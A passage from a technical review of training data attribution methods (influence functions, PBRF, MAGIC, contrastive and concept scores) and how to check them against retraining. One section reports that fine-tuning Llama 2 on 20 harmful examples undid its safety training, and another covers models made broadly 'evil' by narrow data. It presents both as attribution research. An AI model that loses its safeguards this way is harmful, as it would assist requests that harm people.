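- The formula starts from the finished parameters and describes a move to a nearby minimum. Retraining from scratch can end up at a distant one.
- Damping holds the parameters close to where they were.
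- If training stopped early, retraining also goes on fitting the remaining data, which has nothing to do with the removal.
- The formula extends a straight line from a very small change in weight to full removal.
- For large networks, researchers only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian.

In networks trained on images, tables of numbers and text, the first three sources accounted for much more of the discrepancy than the last two. Bae and colleagues call the first three "gaps" because they come from a difference between what retraining measures and what the influence formula approximates. The last two are errors in that approximation.

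That question has an exact form, the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. With the Hessian summed over examples, as elsewhere here, it is

$$\arg\min_\theta \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(f(x_i,\theta),\, f(x_i,\hat\theta)\big) - L(z_{\text{train}}, \theta) + \tfrac{\delta}{2} \lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2 \right]$$

Here f is the model's output and D measures how far that output is from the finished model's. For a squared-error loss, D is half the squared difference between the two. The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data, the second raises the loss on the chosen example, and the third is the damping. The PBRF describes how the finished model would change if it were trained to fit one example worse while keeping its other predictions as they are.

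In the fully trained ten-point regression without damping, this gives the same answer as retraining. The two answers differ if training stops early. After the single step described earlier, the parameters are (0.4, 0.1) and the prediction for (1, 1) is 0.5. If we then remove the rare point with label 1 and train to the minimum, the parameters end at (0.5, 0) and the prediction is still 0.5. The point appears to have no influence only because further training on the common points happened to raise θ₁ by as much as θ₂ fell.

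The PBRF leaves out the further training. It keeps θ₁ at 0.4 and changes the prediction by −0.9. The influence formula gives −0.45 because it still does not account for the rare point's leverage. Both changes have the same sign, while retraining does not change the prediction.

For networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared influence scores with three kinds of measured effect. The table gives the rank correlations.

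| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Only 20 training examples were removed per network, so correlations between about -0.4 and 0.4 could easily be due to chance. The PBRF correlations are well outside that range.

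More weight decay reduced all five parts. More damping made the straight-line estimate and the Hessian approximation more accurate, but widened the gap that damping causes. The experiments showed no strong effect of depth, whereas Basu and colleagues found one.

The high correlations in the last column show that the formula approximates the PBRF well, but not that the PBRF is what a user cares about. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding mislabelled or influential examples, which seems fair because neither task needs an exact forecast. But a publisher who wants to know how a model would have turned out without its articles needs to predict the result of retraining, and the scores did no better than chance at that.

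### How influence fades with further training

Even when retraining starts from the finished model, the score's accuracy depends on how long it goes on. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step t change as one training example's weight falls. For plain gradient descent with step size η,

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, r_t + \eta\, g_{\text{train}}(\theta_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the curvature of the loss that step t works on, and the last term appears only at steps that use the example. The last term is the example's direct effect. The first carries earlier effects forward, because a model with slightly different parameters also takes slightly different steps afterwards. TracIn adds up the direct effects and ignores how later steps alter them.

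If the step size is small, the factor 1 − ηλ is below 1 along a direction with positive curvature, so old effects fade and new ones replace them. If every step also uses the whole dataset, $r_t$ converges to the solution of $r = (I - \eta H)\,r + \eta g$, which is $r = H^{-1}g$, the influence formula. Along a direction with negative curvature, the factor is above 1, so any difference between two runs grows exponentially.

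Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) measured this growth in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*. They continued training an image network and the language model BERT with and without extra weight on 16 training examples, keeping the order of the data and all random choices the same. For each model, the distance between the parameters trained with the extra weight and those trained without it still grew exponentially. The Hessian of the image network had an eigenvalue of about −5, far too negative for ordinary regularisation to offset.

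Schioppa and colleagues then lowered the weight of individual training examples and compared the resulting changes in test loss with the influence scores at each step. For BERT, the scores predicted the changes accurately after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For the image network, the correlation started lower and also declined. They conclude that influence scores can predict the effect of a short period of further training but should not be expected to predict the effect of a full retraining.

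A short period of further training can be enough to fix an error. In one experiment, the 50 training examples that most supported the model's wrong answer on a test example were relabelled with the correct answer, and the model was trained for at most 50 more steps. On film-review sentences, this corrected errors far more often than relabelling random examples did. On photographs, the success rate was only about 2 per cent higher than with random examples.

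### When one removal is small beside the noise

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives another explanation for the poor match with retraining. Because the starting parameters and data order are random, one dataset produces a distribution of models, and each training run draws one. Removing a single example from a large dataset shifts this distribution only slightly, so comparing one model trained with the example to one trained without it mostly shows the difference between two random draws.

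Suppose the test loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing an example raises the average loss by 0.001. It would take 80,000 models trained with the example and 80,000 without it for the rise to be twice its standard error. If removing a hundred similar examples raises the average loss by 0.1, eight models trained with them and eight without are enough.

The figures from K and Søgaard fit this account. If each measured effect is the sum of a part that repeats across runs and a part specific to the run, a correlation of 0.04 between runs means only about 4 per cent of the variance comes from the repeating part. Even a perfect estimate of that part would then correlate at about 0.2 (√0.04) with the effects measured in any one run. A correlation near zero with single retraining runs is therefore weak evidence against a score meant to estimate the average effect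 across runs.

Removing a training example can change more than the average of a distribution. *f-INE* describes two harmful training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 per cent, while removing the second raises it by 1 per cent in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The average effect is the same, but someone who plans to retrain once should remove the first, and someone who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

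In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. Ranking points by the change in the average put a different point first. They suggest also comparing the variances or measuring the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution has to move to become the other.

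Under certain conditions, the recursion for $r_t$ provably converges to the influence formula in networks with many minima, except for a component along completely flat directions. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between their values reached about 0.9 late in training, and the flat component hardly mattered.

This result and the exponential growth that Schioppa and colleagues measured apply under different conditions, so they need not conflict. The proof requires step sizes that shrink towards zero and a run that settles in a local minimum, where no curvature is negative. The image network with an eigenvalue of −5 was far from such a minimum. Influence scores should therefore be more reliable for models trained to convergence with small final steps than for models whose training stopped midway.

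### Following a single training run

Researchers can also remove the noise by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that retraining without an example always gives the same result. They can then estimate this result by applying the recursion to the actual training run.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, study such estimates when an example is left out of only one update. They replay the rest of the run unchanged and measure the change in final loss. Existing methods assumed plain gradient descent, although most current models train with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser. Adding AdamW's rules to the recursion made a large difference. The table gives rank correlations between the estimated and measured effects at the highest and lowest learning rates (step sizes) tested.

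| Model | Assuming plain gradient descent | Using AdamW's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Small image network (CNN) on MNIST | 0.02 to 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.79 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) on instructions | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error comes from treating each update as linear, and this error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps between the removal and the end of training. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors. A reader could use such a formula to identify which scores to distrust. Still, leaving an example out of one update is a smaller change than removing it from a dataset that the model trains on several times.

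Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, estimate the effect of removing examples from the whole run. They divide the expected squared error of any estimate into two parts:

$$\big(\text{estimate} - \text{average effect}\big)^2 + \text{variance between runs}$$

A better method can reduce only the first part. Fixing the seed and data order makes the second part zero. In this setting, MAGIC works backwards through the training run to compute exactly how fast the final test loss changes with the weight of each training example.

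"MAGIC: Near-Optimal Data Attribution for Deep Learning" tests influence estimates by removing random sets containing 1 per cent of the training data and retraining. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between estimated and measured losses was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the best older method. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's estimates were also the right size, whereas those from TRAK and EK-FAC were off by a factor of ten or more.

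The method computes the derivative exactly but extrapolates linearly from it, so the correlation fell as the share of training data removed grew towards 20 per cent. The method also needs a training process that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, which may take some redesign. Each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single test example, the method takes less computation than TRAK or EK-FAC, but for thousands it takes far more.

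In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on language models they trained from scratch. The models had 86 and 152 million parameters and learned from web text mixed with arithmetic in four formats. The test problems combined addition and multiplication in an order that never appeared in training.

The calculation failed over the full run of the smaller model. It works backwards through training, and its numbers grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4 per cent growth multiplies them by more than 10⁵², while the usual 32-bit format only goes up to about 10³⁸. Nearly 45 per cent of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. Capping the numbers produced finite scores, but their rank correlations with retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, which is no better than chance with 12 removed sets in each run.

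MAGIC worked well over short stretches of training. In four 100-step stretches of the larger model's training, the typical correlation with retraining was at least 0.86, and in three of them it was at least 0.99. The correlation was lowest when the model was just starting to solve the test problems. The plain dot product of gradients from one checkpoint had a correlation near zero on the same removals.

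These scores were accurate for only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the new rankings of the same pieces of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the originals. The pattern by type of text did repeat. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts took up 2.1 to 2.6 times their share of the data in both the most helpful and the most harmful 5 per cent of pieces. A large score here means that the loss is sensitive to a piece of text, and the sign may depend on where the training run happened to be.

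Retraining can still clearly show the value of a whole type of training data. After eight passes through data without the worked examples, the larger model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when an equal amount of random text was removed instead. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so this result combines the effects of arithmetic and format.

The next table lists what each kind of comparison measures.

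| Comparison | What it measures | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch over many seeds | the effect on models trained this way, as an average or a distribution | Mlodozeniec and colleagues |
| PBRF | how the finished model would change if it fitted the example worse and kept its other predictions | Bae and colleagues |
| A few more steps with a lower weight on the example | how the finished model responds to a short update | Schioppa and colleagues |
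| Leaving the example out of one update | the effect of using it at that moment | Deng and colleagues |
| Retraining with the same seed and data order | how this particular model would have turned out | Ilyas and Engstrom |

### How to run a retraining check

Before retraining, an investigator has to decide whether to measure the effect on one particular model or the average effect over seeds. The average should guide a decision about licensing a dataset for future models. To investigate an error in one deployed model, the seed and data order need to stay fixed. The investigator also has to choose the quantity to measure in advance, such as the loss on one test example or the probability of one answer.

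If the target is an average, each retraining and the training on the full data should be run with several seeds. A few pilot runs on the full data show how much the measured quantity varies by chance, and so how many seeds are needed.

The next step is to remove the top-ranked examples as a set, retrain, and do the same for several random sets of equal size. Removing any data can change a model, so the effect of removing the top-ranked set is meaningful only in comparison with the random sets. The deletion tests on music models used this design.

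Removing the same amount of data at random may not be a fair comparison. When Lee and colleagues removed web text making up an eighth of the training data, the model solved 15 more test problems than after a random removal. But removing only web text also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50 to 57 per cent, which could explain the gain by itself. For images, drawing the random sets from the same class as the top-ranked examples would guard against a similar problem.

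To test the scores as a whole, researchers use the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. They draw many random sets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the same size, retrain without each one, and compute

$$\text{LDS} = \text{rank correlation}\left( \sum_{i \in S_j} \text{score}_i \, , \; \text{measured change without } S_j \right) \quad \text{over } j = 1, \dots, M$$

The LDS is usually averaged over many test examples. An LDS of 1 means the summed scores rank the removed sets correctly, and an LDS of 0 means they do no better than chance. The standard error for a single test example is about 0.3 with 12 sets and about 0.15 with 48, so small tests can't distinguish a weak method from a useless one.

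A low LDS can also come from noisy measurements. Averaging each measured change over more seeds will raise the LDS of a method that predicts the average well. If the LDS stays low with more seeds, the scores are probably the cause.

A high LDS doesn't mean that the scores are the right size, because multiplying every score by ten leaves the LDS unchanged. In the ten-point regression, removing points one at a time gives a rank correlation of exactly 1, even though the score of the rare point with label 1 is only a third of its true effect. A better check on size is to plot measured changes against estimated ones and fit a line. A slope of 1 means that the scores are about right on average, and a slope of 2 means that they are half as large as they should be.

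A high LDS does not show that any particular score is correct. If 50,000 training examples had effects of similar size that simply add up, and every score were exact except one that was wrongly zero, the correlation over random sets would be about 0.99999. If the example with the missing score had ten times the typical effect, the correlation would still be 0.999. Atypical examples are the most likely to have scores that are too small, and such a score can be badly wrong without visibly affecting the LDS. Checking it requires removing that example and retraining with enough seeds to distinguish its effect from random variation. If the question is about one model, the check is an exact replay of that model's training run without the example.

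## Judging whether high-scoring examples explain an output

A list of high-scoring training examples can count as an explanation in three ways. The examples may have changed the output. They may be relevant to the property that someone wants to explain, such as a fact or a point of grammar. They may also help a person understand the model well enough to predict what it will do. Retraining the model without the examples tests whether they changed the output, reading or labelling them tests whether they are relevant, and an experiment with people tests whether they help someone predict the model's behavior.

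An example can pass one of these tests and fail the others. In the ten-point regression, removing the rare point with label 1 lowers the prediction for (1, 1) from 1 to 0.5, and no other single removal has a larger effect. But the rare point doesn't explain why the model predicts 1 for (1, 1) and only 0.5 for (0, 1), because the difference between the two predictions is θ₁, which depends only on the common points. The rare point may also mislead, since a person who sees only a point at (0, 1) with label 1 would probably expect the model to predict 1 there.

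An example with no influence can also help explain an output. If all eight common points have label 1, removing one of them changes nothing, but anyone who sees that point can correctly guess that the model predicts 1 at (1, 0).

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) points out that people can read an influential example in two ways. Someone shown a training picture of a tiger as the explanation for a prediction may take it as a related case that the model treats similarly, or as a counterfactual, meaning that the loss would have been different without that picture. An influence score estimates only the counterfactual, so a reader who takes the picture as a related case is assuming that the model treats the two cases similarly.

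Relevance also depends on how broadly one defines the property. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* took the 60,000 most influential training sentences for each of 15 grammatical phenomena. Sentences containing the tested construction were more common in this set than in the whole corpus, but most of the 60,000 did not contain it, which is unavoidable for a construction that appears in fewer than 30,000 sentences. Removing the influential sentences that lacked the construction still lowered the model's accuracy more than removing random sentences did. Shared wording does not explain their influence, since for 14 of the 15 phenomena these sentences had less wording in common with the test sentences than the sentences with the construction did.

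### A test with known answers

Relevance is hard to judge when nobody knows which training examples taught the model a property, so Sindlinger and colleagues created cases where they knew. They removed from a corpus all the sentences they could find with a given property, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered version. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For these, they ranked a sample of five million training sentences and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

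The models were versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical:

- Existential "there": "There are few cars" is correct, "There are all cars" is not.
- Wh-islands: "Which girls ran?" is correct, "Which ran girls?" is not.
- Negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation or a question: "I'm not playing anymore" is correct, "I'm playing anymore" is not.
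- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself" is correct, "The boy hurt herself" is not.

The ranking used the influence contrast, which is the score for the correct sentence minus the score for the incorrect one. The table gives results for the largest model. All values are percentages except the number of test cases.

| Property | Accuracy, full and filtered data | Test cases kept | Top ten with the property: plain gradients | TrackStar | K-FAC |
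|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| existential "there" | 98.1, 91.3 | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| wh-islands | 58.7, 44.5 | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| negative polarity items | 86.0, 54.0 | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| reflexives | 75.0, 49.9 | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC did best on all four. The wh-island figures are rough because, in a hand-checked sample, the filter found only 62 per cent of the true cases, and only 62 per cent of what it found was correct.

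Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the top sentences lacking the full property still had partial cues related to the test sentence. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it links "boy" with a masculine pronoun. For negative polarity items, some top sentences had a negation without a polarity item, or a polarity item without a negation.

The hits, however, may reflect less grammar than they seem to. In the largest model, 96 per cent of the hits for reflexives contained the same reflexive as the test sentence, and 79 per cent of those for polarity items contained the same item. If the method had found the general rule, we might expect more hits with other words that follow it.

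BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share with a query, found reflexives perfectly. But this test favors word matching, because the two test sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", and the filter that defined the property also looked for particular word forms. BM25 matched the best influence method on wh-islands and did worse on everything else.

### Why facts are harder

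For facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of, a sentence counted as a hit if it named both entities. Hits made up at most 35 per cent of the ten highest-scoring examples for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, and at most 26 per cent for a model trained on Wikipedia. These rates are far above chance, because the sentences that the researchers filtered out for all the facts together made up about 1 per cent of either corpus.

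With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the top ten examples mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Others stated the same relation for a different pair, or contained a phrase like "capital of" with neither entity. A sentence that mentions only Paris may make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about cities, even though it doesn't state where Paris is.

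About 22 per cent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to rescaling the gradients to length one. If token gradients are again perpendicular and equally long, and the test gradient points in the same direction as one name's gradient, an example of T tokens that mentions the name once has a cosine of 1/√T with the test gradient. The cosine is 0.5 for a four-token fragment and 0.16 for a forty-token sentence.

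The low hit rates for facts are partly due to the experiment's design. When an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, the researchers also filtered out sentences that named only that entity. Removing those sentences may have contributed to the filtered model's failure, yet they count as misses in the ranking.

It is also less certain that the filtering caused the failures. The full Wikipedia model correctly answered 659 of the facts with enough support in the corpus. The filtered model got 261 of those wrong, but it also correctly answered 158 that the full model had got wrong. One possible reason for the gains is that removing the sentences about Warsaw makes the model less likely to answer "Warsaw" for other countries. The two models were also trained on their data in different orders, and each was trained only once. Some of the 261 losses could therefore be side effects or noise, with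 no particular sentences for an influence method to find. The evidence that filtering caused the failures is stronger for existential "there", where the filtered model lost 69 cases and gained one.

### Subtracting the score for a wrong answer

The influence contrast is simple to write down, because an influence score is linear in the test gradient:

$$\text{contrast} = (g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}})^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$$

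The contrast cancels whatever the two test gradients have in common. If the two answers share a topic, style and format, it removes most of what these contribute, including the answer-format effect that dominated the plain gradient comparisons.

The same idea answers the question about (1, 1) and (0, 1) in the ten-point regression. The formula predicts that removing the rare point with label 1 lowers both predictions by 0.25, so its contrast is zero. Removing a common point with label 1 lowers only the prediction for (1, 1), by 0.0625, so its contrast is −0.0625. The rare point has the largest effect on each prediction, but the contrast excludes it because it doesn't affect the difference between them.

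The contrast does not change the training gradient, so a badly fitted or rare example can still rank first if its gradient lies along the difference between the two test gradients. RelatIF instead rescales the training side and leaves the test side unchanged. Rescaling the two test gradients separately to length one, as Sindlinger and colleagues do, also makes the cancellation incomplete unless the gradients already had the same length.

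The contrast mattered most where the two answers had a lot in common. For reflexives and polarity items, ranking by the correct sentence alone found far fewer relevant sentences than ranking by the contrast. For existential "there", wh-islands and facts, the two rankings were fairly similar.

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, looked for the training data behind false statements in machine-written summaries by comparing each error with a version that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. They argue that making a wrong output less likely is not enough, because the probability may move to another wrong output. This problem does not arise with two classes, where lowering the probability of one raises that of the other, but free text has countless alternatives.

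One method trains two copies of the model for a few steps instead of computing the gradient product. One copy trains on the corrected outputs and the other on the wrong ones. A training example gets a high score if its loss is higher under the first copy than under the second. The method then trains a separate classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, which smooths out noise in individual scores.

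To test this, they planted errors in a set of news summaries, for instance by changing "England" to "China" in 2,383 of them, about 1 per cent of the data. They scored each method on how well it ranked the altered summaries above the rest, with 100 being perfect. Over four such swaps, the method averaged 93, compared with 13 for BM25 and 3 for TracIn.

For the swap of "London" with "Belfast", the full method scored 96, compared with 86 without the classifier and 18 without the contrast. Adding both to TracIn raised its score from 2 to 87, so the contrast accounts for much more of the improvement than the short bursts of training do.

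They also tested the effect on real errors. A model trained on summaries of *New York Times* articles sometimes named people the article did not mention. Starting from 20 corrected summaries, they removed the training examples that each method ranked highest and retrained the model.

| Training examples removed | Number removed | Rate of invented names |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 18.1% |
| ranked highest by TracIn | 50,000 | 17.9% |
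| ranked highest by BM25 | 50,000 | 14.8% |
| ranked highest by the contrastive method | 50,000 | 5.2% |
| summaries that an automatic name check flagged | 23,000 | 7.1% |

The contrastive method beat the direct name check only by removing twice as much data, and its summaries matched the human-written ones slightly less well. Still, removing those examples clearly had the intended effect, and the examples were relevant to the error. The scores are weaker evidence of which example caused any one false name, because they concern a kind of error and because the classifier adds a further step between an example's score and its own influence.

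*Analyzing the Use of Influence Functions for Instance-Specific Data Filtering* (2022) reports a similar finding in machine translation. In its experiment, subtracting the gradients of two candidate translations made it easier to find planted mistranslations of months and country names.

The explanation a contrast gives depends on which alternative someone chooses. Comparing "himself" with "herself" favours sentences about gender, while comparing it with "themselves" favours sentences about number.

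### Scoring a concept instead of an output

Sometimes the question is about a trait that no single output captures, such as flattery or a willingness to do harm. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the test loss with a measure of the trait inside the model. A language model represents each input as a long list of numbers at every layer, its activations. Earlier research found directions in this space that track traits, so that activations further along the direction go with more of the trait. If v is such a direction and a(x) the activations for a test input x, the score is

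$$\text{concept score} = \big(\nabla\, v^{\top} a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$$

where the gradient is again taken over the parameters. An ordinary influence score includes every word of the test output, whether or not it has anything to do with the trait. The concept score drops the wording as a target and keeps only what moves the activations along v. Like the contrast, it changes only the test side, so curvature and the length of the training gradient still affect it.

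Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on extreme opinions, and it answered a question about revenge with violent advice. The answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. They grouped the training data by theme and added up the scores in each group. The top themes under ordinary influence included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while those under the concept score for "evil" included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. This is one chosen example, and the theme labels are approximate.

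The retraining experiments are better evidence. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on four datasets in which half the examples contained extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or faulty arithmetic. Training on such narrow material can make a model behave badly in general. For each method, they removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how evil its answers were. On all four datasets, removing examples by concept score lowered the evil rating more than removing them by ordinary influence score.

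The concept score took about as long to compute as the ordinary one, 1,170 seconds against 1,161 for a thousand examples. A much simpler method, which only measures how far a training example's activations lie along v, took 57 seconds. It sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data, where the harmful half does not look evil, but it did best on a dataset of real conversations. A model trained on the 5 per cent of that dataset it rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of it, and had an evil score of 0.8 out of 100 compared with about 2.3.

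The usefulness of a concept score depends on how well its direction, v, isolates the concept. If v tracks angry language as well as harmful intent, angry but harmless examples will score high. The experiments also favour the method over scores that target particular outputs, because the direction and the judge's question were both about the same trait. That is fair if the goal is to explain the trait.

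### Choosing a few examples to show

Nobody can read thousands of training examples, so an explanation for a person has to include only some of them. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) describes a trade-off between completeness and simplicity. An explanation is complete if it includes every training example that supports the prediction, and simple if it includes only a few. In the ten-point regression, the prediction for (1, 1) depends on all ten points, so any shorter list is incomplete.

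The training examples shown to explain an output are usually the highest-scoring ones. Barshan and colleagues argued that users may lose trust if the same badly fitted example appears as the explanation for many different images, though they did not test this on users. Near-copies are another problem, because a reader learns little more from five versions of an example than from one.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, propose a way to score a selection without retraining. They try to rebuild the test gradient as a weighted average of the selected examples' gradients:

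$$\text{selection relevance} = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{test}} \rVert^2}{\lVert g_{\text{test}} - \sum_i w_i\, g_i \rVert^2}, \qquad w_i \geq 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The measure is a ratio in decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm), with its numerator and denominator each averaged over many test examples. At 0 dB, the selection is no better than a list of zeros.

The ten-point regression shows why a varied set of examples can score higher on this measure. The two points with the largest influence scores in absolute value are the two rare ones. The best weighted average of their gradients is (0, −0.5), while the test gradient is (−0.5, −0.5), so the ratio is 2, or 3 dB. One common and one rare point, both with label 1, give an average gradient of (−0.25, −0.25) and a ratio of 4, or 6 dB.

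Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three small language models on a large set of instructions. They selected ten training examples for each of 1,000 test cases, using two gradient-based methods, DataInf and LESS, as well as BM25.

| Selection of ten examples | Selection relevance |
|---|---|
| most influential, two gradient-based methods | −22.9 and −22.3 dB |
| random | −2.6 dB |
| least influential, same two methods | −0.1 dB |
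| most shared words (BM25) | 22.2 dB |
| BM25, chosen for coverage as well | 30.0 dB |

The most influential examples score worse than random ones at explaining an output, but the score also penalises long gradients because the weights must add up to 1. If a single training gradient points in exactly the same direction as the test gradient but is ten times as long, the error is nine times as long as the test gradient and the score is −19 dB. The most influential examples score −22.9 dB, which means their error is about 14 times as long as the test gradient. This is possible only if the selected gradients are very long. The least influential examples probably score well because their gradients are short, which keeps their average close to zero and their score close to 0 dB.

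The BM25 result, by contrast, is surprisingly high. At 22 dB, the error is only about 8 per cent of the length of the test gradient. The average of ten gradients from unrelated texts would be very unlikely to match the test gradient this closely, so the training set probably contains near-copies of some test cases.

Schoenegger and Roth checked the score by training each model for one step on the selected examples and measuring whether its original answer became more likely. The rank correlation between the change in likelihood and selection relevance was 0.09 over all selections and 0.58 among those above 0 dB. The score therefore seems informative when it is positive, but of little use for judging how bad a selection is when it is negative.

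One way to improve coverage is to pick examples one at a time from the hundred that rank highest. Each pick balances an example's influence against how well it represents the examples in the hundred that earlier picks don't cover. When choosing the most influential examples, this raised the scores of the gradient-based selections by up to about 3 dB, but they still scored far below random selection.

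Tailor and colleagues also choose examples one at a time, by how much each would reduce the remaining uncertainty about the test prediction. In the ten-point regression, suppose both parameters start with a variance of 1 and the labels have a noise variance of 1. The prediction for (1, 1) then has a variance of 2. Adding either a common point or a rare point first would lower it by 0.5. If the first point is common, a second common point would lower the variance by only another 0.17, while a rare one would still lower it by 0.5, so the method picks the rare one. Because the measure ignores labels, it shows which points reduced uncertainty about the prediction but not which points raised the prediction. It could therefore pick a point with label 0 to explain a high prediction.

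### What is known about readers

Schoenegger and Roth did no user study, and note that one would be needed to show whether such explanations help people. *ProtoTEx* (2022) reports a related test with people. Its text classifier bases its decisions on learned prototypes and can show the training examples nearest to them. Participants saw five training examples and guessed the classifier's decision. They were right 50 per cent of the time with the method's examples and 43.3 per cent with random ones. Pure guessing would give 40 per cent.

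Much of that difference comes from cases where participants gave no answer. They could not make a prediction in 8 per cent of cases with the method's examples, compared with 23.3 per cent with random ones. When they did answer, they were right about 54 per cent of the time with the method's examples and 56 per cent with random ones. The method's examples therefore made people more willing to guess, but apparently no more accurate. Participants also did better when the classifier was right (57 per cent) than when it was wrong (43 per cent), although wrong decisions are usually the ones that need explaining.

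Explanations that mark important words have had similar trouble. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), crowdworkers read 60 film reviews, 40 of them with such an explanation of the model's decision, and tried to guess its decisions on the other 20. The explanations did not clearly help. This result is only weak evidence about explanations that show training examples.

Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, asked what people would want from attribution tools. They interviewed ten people who work with machine learning in fields like health care and recruitment, then surveyed 31 model developers. Developers were the most likely users. They wanted explanations that stay stable and that they can adapt to their own hunches while debugging, and they generally preferred groups of training examples to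 single ones. This preference fits the technical evidence that scores for single examples vary most between training runs. Because the study asked people what they need, it can't show whether the scores would meet those needs.

### The case for influence functions and its critics

Defenders of influence functions argue that a score can be useful even if it disagrees with leave-one-out retraining, which is itself noisy. Researchers can use the score to form a hypothesis about what a model has learned, then test that hypothesis directly.

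Grosse and colleagues found that a training passage lost almost all its influence if it mentioned two linked phrases in the opposite order from the test sentence. This implied that a model trained on "A is B" would not learn "B is A", and separate experiments later confirmed this. Making the prediction did not require knowing the exact leave-one-out effect of any passage.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence scores often point to the wrong data. They fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. The harmful examples were enough to undo a model's safety training. On Llama 2, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.2 per cent to about 90 per cent, with or without the harmless examples. They then checked how often the training example with the highest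 score for a harmful reply was harmful.

On Llama 2, three gradient-based methods were right at least 92.5 per cent of the time when the data had equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, but 0.1 to 7.3 per cent of the time when 8 per cent of the data was harmful. Comparing the model's internal states was right 97.7 per cent of the time. For a reply about insider trading, one gradient-based method ranked a text about recycling paper first, while comparing internal states ranked one about identity theft first.

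The harmful examples resemble one another, so the influence could be divided among them, but that would not explain why a text about recycling ranked at the top. Picking at random would be right 8 per cent of the time, so something about the harmless examples must have raised their scores systematically. One possible cause is gradients with large norms, since none of the three methods normalises them.

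Still, the experiment tested relevance and did not retrain the model without the top-ranked examples. It also favours methods based on resemblance, because the right answer was always an example of the same kind. When Kachler and colleagues searched for toxic chat examples, plain gradient similarity did better than internal states, so the order of the methods depends on the task. Even internal states found only part of the harmful data. On the other model, Mistral, their top-ranked example was harmful 96 per cent of the time, but their top 20 contained only 16 per cent of the harmful examples.

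Li and colleagues blame rough approximations of the Hessian, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and, most fundamentally, the definition of influence. They argue that a change in a model's parameters need not change its behaviour. This objection to the influence score is too strong, because the score multiplies the parameter change by the test gradient, so a change that doesn't affect the test loss adds nothing to the score. A better objection is that the loss can change without the behaviour changing. For example, a harmful reply can become slightly more likely while the model still refuses. Contrasts and concept scores address this by measuring influence on the choice or the trait in question.

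The evidence supports using influence scores to find candidates, provided that someone then tests them. Which test matters depends on the purpose.

| Purpose | Score to use | Check to run | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining one output | contrast with a plausible alternative, or a concept score for a trait; normalise the training gradients | read the top examples for the property, compare them with a BM25 list, then retrain without them and without random sets | the same examples appear for unrelated outputs, or many are short fragments |
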